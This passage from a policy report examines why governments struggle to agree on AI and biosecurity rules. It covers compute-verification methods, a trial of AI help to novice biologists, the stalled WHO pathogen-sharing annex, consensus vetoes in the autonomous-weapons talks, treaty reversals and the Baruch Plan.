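| Automatic sorting of computing jobs | Whether a job is probably AI training | Works where the operator cooperates |
| Timed signals to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Electrical sensors | Whether a chip's activity matches its declared use | Laboratory measurements |
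| Secure hardware inside chips | Which program a chip ran | Exists for single chips, not for whole clusters |
| Recorders on network cables | What data entered and left a cluster | Design |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the run happened as declared | Proposed, with some early research |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations a chip performed | Proposed; no working prototype |

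The usable methods mostly involve sending people to inspect sites or reading records that someone else keeps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It suggests trying such methods first on export controls, where the United States already has a reason to trace chips. Ansari found that none of the existing EU, American or British AI rules included an independent technical means of checking how much computing power a company had used, so regulators rely on the company's own figure.

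Work on sensors has reached the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws while it trains a model, runs a finished one or does something unrelated to AI. A monitor could compare these readings with what the operator declared. Scaling from one chip on a test bench to a data centre with tens of thousands would be a large step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which is at an earlier stage, proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later.

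One of the more ambitious methods is to replay part of a training run. In a scheme Ansari describes, each chip would save a snapshot of the model at intervals and compute a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would later declare how the training went. An inspector would pick a stretch of the run and repeat it from one snapshot to the next, on computers that both countries trusted. If the result matched the developer's record, the inspector would know that this part of the declaration was true without taking a copy of the model home. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme is both secure and efficient enough for a frontier model.

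The immature methods are therefore the ones that would most ease the conflict between transparency and security. They would verify one fact about a data centre and reveal little else, as the sensor was supposed to do at the missile factory. Ansari cites estimates that secure chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so states could not rely on them before about 2032.

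Until then, physical access could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that data centre inspections can often replace technical methods that do not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think that permanent inspectors, cameras and power measurements, with a shutdown as the last resort, would be enough to control any site the inspectors know about. But they considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, and the method cannot be used where a government refuses to admit inspectors.

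A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets, if both states trust the organisation. Iraq had reason to distrust the UN inspection teams there, since the CIA had placed its own people in them.

### Whether AI commitments are impossible to verify

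In September, David Sacks compared AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and said "we can't verify". The Associated Press reported his view that nobody could check whether China honoured any AI commitment. Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar in May 2026 and still co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

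Sacks was arguing against a general slowdown when he told CBS News that if Americans "just pause all development, they will race ahead", and his claim is strong in that case. A pause on all development would cover new ideas, small experiments and improvements to existing models, and most of this work doesn't require a building that a satellite could identify. His claim is just as strong for a promise to delete a dangerous model, because no inspector can prove that the last copy is gone. It also applies to the understanding from Shenzhen that humans will take part in military decisions, because someone watching a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer approved it.

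It is less clear whether a cap on the largest training runs could be verified. Other countries could find most of the data centres big enough to break the cap, and inspectors could count the chips there. But inspectors would currently need close and continuous access to establish that each run stayed below the cap. Such checks seem possible, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to allow them. The Trump administration, for example, would probably not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

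Sacks's claim is weak for a commitment to publish test results, because anyone can see whether a company has published them. Another laboratory with access to the same model can repeat the tests. Many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, so American testers would not need permission. Repeating the tests would not reveal an unreleased model or a result that the company left out, but a company that made a false claim about a public model would risk being caught. Incident reports can also be partly checked, because a country attacked by an AI agent has its own records of what happened.

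The comparison with the Cold War does little to support Sacks's argument, because the superpowers could not verify most limits on their weapons either. Negotiators fitted the agreements to what they could check, and according to Coe and Vaynman, most covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own, often by satellite.

Sacks was more open to limited promises a few months earlier. In May he said the United States and China might agree on standards for cybersecurity, and cited their 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear weapons as a success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Nobody inspects compliance with that understanding, so he apparently thinks some commitments are worth having without verification.

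The wording of a commitment also affects whether anyone can check it. In the White House accord, the six companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argues in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. If the accord said that each company "shall" name an outside auditor by a certain date, a journalist could check it with a phone call.

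## Disagreement about which risks matter and who should pay and benefit

Even with perfect inspectors, governments would first have to agree on what to inspect for and who should pay. Their official strategies set different priorities, which is why so many people blame those differences for the lack of global standards.

### What governments put first

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Its three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and American leadership abroad. The first article of the EU AI Act also supports innovation, but pairs it with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. For many risky uses of AI, the EU requires the maker to show that a product is safe before selling it, as it does for lifts and medical devices.

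China's government wants economic development and political stability. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027, and its rules for public chatbots require answers that uphold "core socialist values".

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a principle and say a separate AI law is not yet needed. The Indian government also subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy (2024) focuses mostly on infrastructure, skills, data, and uses in fields such as farming and health. India and many developing countries judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

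Governments with different priorities can see the same rule very differently. If a rule limited developers to offering their most powerful biological tools to laboratories they had vetted, a European regulator might consider it a sensible precaution, but a university in Nairobi might expect the vetting to favour institutions the developers already knew.

But governments rarely have only one priority, so a strategy that shows what a government wants most is weak evidence of what it would refuse. The EU has delayed some of the AI Act's duties, partly to help its companies. Kenya has no frontier developer, yet it belongs to the network of testing institutes, and its leader signed the Norwegian–Finnish call for mandatory testing.

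### What the evidence on AI and biology leaves open

Governments might agree more if they knew how large the risks were. The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous kinds of laboratory work shows how hard the risks are to measure.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

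In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. AI seemed more useful for growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

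AI users were no more likely to finish, but they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial was too small to measure AI's effect on them reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

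The researchers also provided a working laboratory and its supplies, which an attacker would have to find. But models have improved since mid-2025, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AI developers have been more worried. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That November it said that Claude Opus 4.5 did not reach its next threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in biology when it released the model in February 2026.

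These statements don't settle the matter either, because they rest largely on written tests, small trials and expert judgement. The Boston trial suggests that strong results on written tests can overstate what a beginner will achieve in the lab. Developers also have mixed motives, since a warning can advertise a model's power and a reassuring result makes the model easier to sell.

Two governments can therefore read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. A government that puts that chance at 1 in 100 without the rule expects the rule to save $5 billion a year, so it supports it. A government that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects to save only $500 million a year, half of what the rule costs. The Boston trial could not show which government was right, because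 it measured how far AI helps a beginner with laboratory tasks, not how many people would attempt an attack.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The clearest conflict about who should benefit is over vaccines. When a new virus appears, scientists need samples of it, or its genetic sequence, to develop tests, vaccines and medicines. The country where the outbreak starts may have the virus but no company that can make a vaccine.

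In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians probably could not have afforded. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with an arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts and make yearly payments for access to samples. No such arrangement covered coronaviruses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many poorer countries shared samples quickly but got vaccines last, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026).

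#### The proposed exchange

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and sequence data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produced to fight it, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* (2025), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula reported. A company that made 50 million doses in a month would therefore set aside about 10 million for the WHO and donate at least 5 million of them. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

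The members left the terms of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. Under the resolution and agreement text (WHO, 2025), countries can sign the agreement only after the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, adopts the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

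Making the agreement depend on the annex probably protects the countries that would supply the samples, because wealthier countries would have less reason to finish negotiating the benefits if the agreement took effect first. But this condition also means a dispute over one article holds up all the others, including those on preventing outbreaks. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained in September 2026 that the annex was keeping the whole agreement "hostage".

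#### Two models for sharing pathogens

The main dispute is between the EU and the Africa Group, which has the support of a 33-member alliance called the Group for Equity. Each side has proposed a complete system, and the two proposals have a lot in common, as Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, approved databases and legally binding contracts. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier, so that its origin and recipients could be traced.

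Under the Africa Group's "federated model", countries or regions would keep control of their samples and raw data. A manufacturer would have to accept local access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could see the data. The EU's "hybrid model" would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes of access, with lighter conditions for some users.

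More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. They wanted manufacturers to pay a subscription, share technology and license others to make pandemic products. The EU and other industrialised countries argued against applying the full requirements to every user from the earliest stage of research. Buder reports that they were concerned rigid contracts would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

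A contract full of manufacturing duties might deter a three-person start-up that has an idea for an antibody test but does not know whether it will ever have a product. But if a large company can download a sequence anonymously and make a profitable vaccine from it, the WHO has no contract to enforce. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries have been asking for such anonymous access. A contract whose duties increased as research approached a saleable product could largely address both concerns.

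European negotiators can also point out that companies may find a sequence in an open database anyway. Pakistan's delegation answered in November that finding data was different from having lawful and traceable access to it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the delegation as saying, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

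The same conflict affects details that look technical. Many developed countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because their scientists may find a new virus in a remote area where it poses no immediate risk to people.

The two sides also disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens from such outbreaks without promising vaccines or medicines in return. He writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. One delegate told the group that developing countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens unless they received benefits early.

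#### The missed deadline and the latest session

Members were supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026, but they could not agree on a text, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. The Assembly also required the annex to include legally binding contracts with the WHO, but did not specify what the contracts would say.

Meetings in July and September ended without agreement. At the ninth session, from 2 to 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of "significant progress" on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators still had no finished annex and plan three more sessions in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

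Differing interests explain this deadlock better than great-power rivalry. The EU and the African states are not military competitors. The United States, which has left the WHO, is not taking part in the negotiations, while China belongs to the Group for Equity along with India, Brazil and Indonesia. Verification is a smaller obstacle. Developing countries want to trace who uses their samples, but even perfect tracing would not determine what a company owed for using them.

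Money and donated doses might not be enough to end the dispute, because many African governments want to depend less on outside help. At a public health conference in Addis Ababa in November, they promised more domestic health funding and investment in local manufacturing, according to allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026). A country that hopes to make its own vaccines has more use for a licence and technical help than for a shipment of doses. Licences and technical help are also harder for companies to give, since they could create new competitors.

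### When each side wants its own standard

The dispute over the two models resembles a game in which both players want a common standard, but each prefers that its own model be the standard. In the table, the Africa Group's payoff comes first and the EU's second. As with the earlier games, the numbers are only illustrative.

| | EU accepts the federated model | EU insists on the hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
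| Africa Group insists on the federated model | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Africa Group accepts the hybrid model | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the Africa Group and the EU both adopt the federated model, the Africa Group gets a payoff of 3 and the EU gets 2. If both adopt the hybrid model, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different models, they have no common system and both get nothing.

Once the two sides had agreed, neither would want to cheat, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. If the EU has adopted the federated model, the Africa Group loses 3 points by switching and the EU loses 2. The agreement would need little policing, but the two sides still have to choose which agreement to adopt.

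Each side may hold out, hoping the other will give way. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and the negotiators look ten years ahead. A side that gives way now gets 2 points a year, or 20 in total. If it holds out for a year and the other side then gives way, it gets nothing in the first year and 3 points in each of the other nine, or 27 in total. If it holds out for a year and then has to give way itself, it gets 18.

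Let *r* be the probability that the other side gives way after a year. Holding out is the better choice when

27*r* + 18(1 − *r*) > 20

which is true when *r* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. Both sides can easily be that optimistic at once, and then both wait and get nothing for the year. If the negotiators were thinking only three years ahead, holding out would gain them nothing even if they were certain to win.

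The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that caring about the future makes it easier for governments to keep an agreement, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it also makes the terms more valuable, so governments bargain harder over them. Temporary rules with a fixed review date would give each side less reason to hold out.

A payment can help too. If the Africa Group accepted the hybrid model and the EU gave up half a point in return, perhaps by funding laboratories, each would get 2.5 points. The negotiators can also combine parts of the two models, an option not shown in the table. Their progress in November may mean they have started to.

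The game leaves out that failure is probably worse for the Africa Group than for the EU. European companies can get some sequences without a treaty, while a poor country without a treaty has no claim on their vaccines. If a year without agreement is worth 1 point to the EU instead of 0, holding out is worthwhile if the EU thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the Africa Group will give way. A serious outbreak that left European laboratories without samples would make waiting worse for the EU.

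Some disputes over AI standards have the same form. American and European officials might both prefer a single compute threshold, with each side favoring the level in its own laws. But companies can comply with two thresholds, so failure to agree does less harm than it would in the game in the table. The game also does not describe a government that would rather have no common standard, as the Trump administration often seems to.

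### Whether governments fear the same things

Governments' priorities may differ less than their strategies suggest. According to GCSP's commentary, governments with very different political systems keep naming the same four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that people cannot control.

Official texts support much of this. The four dangers are close to those in the European Code of Practice. Despite its emphasis on winning, the American AI Action Plan asks agencies to evaluate whether frontier models pose cyber risks or could help people develop biological and other weapons. It also favours screening DNA orders. China's AI safety framework covers the misuse of biological knowledge and loss of control. Agreement is strongest on weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control is more disputed, and GCSP's commentary calls it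 the hardest of the four to define.

The commentary also finds agreement on remedies. It proposes extra scrutiny for models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations, tests before release, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Some of its evidence is weaker here because it includes safety frameworks from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. These frameworks show what some developers think is sensible, but not what their governments would require of everyone. President Trump's order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary testing and rejects compulsory licensing.

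Governments can share a concern about a danger without agreeing on a policy, as GCSP's commentary points out. To agree on a rule, they must also decide how likely the danger is, how much they would spend to reduce it, and whether an official can stop a release. The United States and the EU still disagree on the last question.

The overlap still gives negotiators a useful starting point. They could write a common list of dangerous capabilities without first settling who may stop a release, and laboratories in different countries could then test for the same things. The overlap also weakens the claim that the major powers have no common standard for frontier models because they fear different things. For biological threats, disagreement over who pays and who benefits is a more convincing explanation, as the talks on the annex show.

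Poorer countries have asked for similar help in return for joining AI agreements, mostly computing power and training. They have less bargaining power than in the pandemic talks, because vaccine developers may need their virus samples, while the companies that train frontier models can mostly do without their consent. Because of the weakest-link problem, they have more influence over synthetic DNA, and wealthy governments would protect their own people by paying for screening abroad.

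## Vetoes in negotiations and reversals at home

Even when most governments want the same rule, the procedure for adopting it may let a few opposing governments block it. Within a country, a minority of legislators can likewise block a treaty the president has signed, or a new president can abandon it.

### How consensus differs from voting

Under a consensus rule, a text passes if no participating state objects, so a state that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent.

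Suppose five states are negotiating a limit on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and the strictest limits they would accept are 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. By majority vote, they could adopt a limit of 7, because three of the five would accept it. By consensus, they could adopt nothing stricter than 1, even though the average of the strictest limits they would accept is 6.2. If more states joined that would accept limits up to 9, the average would rise, but the strictest limit possible by consensus would still be 1.

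Large forums are especially exposed to vetoes. If each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, the chance that none would object would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. With ten states, it would be about 90%. Real governments follow their allies and trade concessions, so the chance of agreement is usually higher.

States accept vetoes because a treaty binds only those that join it, so a majority cannot make the minority obey. If the state that would accept the least is also the only one with the technology, a treaty among the others would leave it unrestrained. Powerful states would avoid a forum where they could be outvoted on their own weapons, and small states like being able to block deals that powerful states make at their expense.

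### The negotiations on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the general law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, so an army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants. The CCW's 128 members have not agreed on specific bans or limits for autonomous weapons.

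Members agreed in 2013 to hold the first talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and members told the group only to continue its work. Diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if only countries that made no such weapons joined it, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

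In 2023 the members gave the group three years to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what they removed, including references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. The report still affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. By then 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership.

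#### The conference of November 2026

The members' five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. Delegates then met in private for much of the week.

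The proposal lost most of its content between Thursday and Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the successive drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigned for a treaty.

| When | What states would do | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | The starting proposal, with majority support |
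| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | It might not be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions | It might not be binding at all |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

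It is unclear how isolated Russia was. Løvold reports that its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing them. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the BWC talks, said "Nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries stood behind Russia.

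Some evidence supports Meyer's view. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye all preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting. American delegates looked for a compromise but hesitated over a binding treaty. As in the BWC talks of 2001, one public refusal meant the others did not have to reveal their own positions. Under a consensus rule, more states may therefore object than do so openly.

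The two-year mandate commits states to very little. The expert group will write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). No government has to stop building or using any weapon in the meantime, and any member can block the result in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was "still open", but it was already open before the conference.

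#### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has discussed the same weapons. In 2023, 164 states supported its first resolution on them in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The group counted 156 supporters for the 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine that abstained.

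These votes overstate how many governments would accept a limit. The resolutions are recommendations, and a state with no autonomous weapons gives up nothing by voting for them. In September, only 76 states had called for binding negotiations, less than half the number that voted for the resolution a month later.

The votes are better evidence about the opponents, because a single "no" vote can't block a resolution in the Assembly, so a government that casts one probably means it. The United States supported the 2023 resolution, which mainly requested a report, and opposed the one in 2026. The later resolution called for more, but the American government had also changed.

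China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, and a month later The Guardian counted it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. While Russia was blocking the protocol, China could appear open to it without having to accept any particular limit.

### Promises that a later government can undo

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of disabled people, but this fell five votes short, even though the convention drew heavily on American law. In 1999 a treaty banning nuclear tests got only 48 votes.

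The Senate has also approved far-reaching treaties. It approved the BWC unanimously in 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into American factories, by 74 to 26 in 1997. The two-thirds rule does not rule out a treaty on frontier AI, but one would need many Republican votes even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

A president can join some agreements without Senate approval, but the next president can leave them the same way. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval does not guarantee that a commitment will last either. President Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 without another Senate vote.

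The United States joined the WHO in 1948 with the approval of Congress, which reserved the country's right to leave on a year's notice. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on his first day back, in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

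AI policy has been just as unstable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, and his own order of June 2026 made such cooperation voluntary. A foreign government that had relied on Biden's order for information about American models would have lost that source after 15 months.

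The EU also changed course when the Digital Omnibus delayed some of the AI Act's duties. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay required a new law, which took the Parliament and the member states' governments about eight months to pass, and the duties remain in law. A partner country can plan for a delayed European rule more easily than for an American order that may be revoked in a day.

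Other countries' positions also change with their governments. Germany's incoming coalition promised in 2021 to seek a binding international ban on autonomous weapons. By November 2026, under a different coalition, Germany was among the countries that preferred a non-binding text.

If each election carries a one-in-four chance that a new government will drop a commitment, the chance that the commitment survives three elections is 0.75^3, or 42%. At those odds, another country may reasonably refuse to give up something it cannot get back, such as a research programme or a trade secret. It risks less in an agreement where both sides give something each year and can stop when the other does. Reversals can also strengthen a rule, as when the November 2026 policy on DNA screening replaced suppliers' own declarations with independent tests, but a partner cannot know in advance whether the next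 reversal will strengthen or weaken it.

### Whether a state could carry out what it signed

A government that keeps its commitments still needs people and equipment to apply a standard. In the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American AI testing body at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. The British institute reports £66 million, about the same amount. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024.

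The imbalance looks stranger given how many models each country produces. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Lee and Hedlin, counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain. If a standard required the American body to test 20 models a year, the body's whole budget would come to $750,000 per model, which would have to cover salaries and computing power. This figure leaves out help from other agencies and national laboratories, which may be considerable.

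Money is only part of the problem. Britain's institute has the larger budget but cannot make a company hand over a model. China's government has wide power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it has divided AI oversight among several agencies, and that many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that have no right to demand access.

The United States could match British spending for another $75 million a year, a tiny sum in the federal budget. Its low spending suggests low priority more than inability to pay. But until Congress increases the funding, the United States would struggle to carry out a testing standard it signed.

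### What majority voting would have changed

Under majority voting, the CCW would probably have started negotiating a binding protocol in November, since at least 70 of its 128 members had already asked for negotiations. A two-thirds rule would have required 86 members, which also seems achievable because The Guardian reported that more than 100 states wanted new law.

Russia and the United States would then have had to decide whether to take part. Their votes in the General Assembly suggest that they would have refused to join a strong protocol, so the veto mostly revealed a refusal that would have come anyway. But it also led the states that were willing to bind themselves to give up the word "negotiate" and the promise of prohibitions. They did so to keep the two powers in the process, though neither power promised to accept a limit in return.

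States can escape a veto by taking a treaty to a forum that decides by vote, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. More than 100 states have since joined, including Britain, France, Germany and China, all major arms exporters. The veto had been the main obstacle, because the treaty could achieve much of its purpose without the three countries that blocked it. But voting did not bring in every important country. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

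A veto therefore causes failure when the agreement could work without the objector. The BWC's proposed scientific advisory body, for example, could advise willing governments even if Iran or Russia stayed away. Similarly, the General Assembly's AI panel could begin work even though the United States voted against its appointment.

Changing the voting rule helps much less when an agreement depends on the objector's cooperation. The WHO's constitution lets its members adopt an agreement by a two-thirds vote, so no single country has a formal veto over the annex on sharing pathogens. Members still seek consensus, because a text adopted over the EU's objections would not cover many of the vaccine makers it was meant to bind. Similarly, the UN General Assembly could vote for limits on frontier models by a large majority, but American and Chinese developers would have no duty to follow them until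 their own governments agreed.

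## What earlier agreements on dangerous technology show

Governments have sometimes persuaded the countries that held a dangerous technology to limit it or give it up, but they have also failed when nearly everyone agreed on the danger. Nuclear energy, chemical weapons, the ozone layer, genetic engineering and human cloning are useful cases to compare because they differ in who held the technology, what the holders stood to lose, how others could check on them, and what happened to countries that stayed out of an agreement.

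### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials seriously considered giving them up. A five-member board, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading expert, proposed a system of international control in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The board doubted that inspections would work, but a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American uranium plant, points out that international inspectors use them today.

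The board wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge its intentions, whereas an inspector under the BWC would have to. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

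Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn Soviet secrets and then leave, having given up little. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to check compliance.

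Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal where its uranium was while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have made the United States give up its bombs before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building some. American officials also saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, because the United States was rapidly bringing its own troops home, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

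In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Stalin's determination to build a bomb was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They add that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

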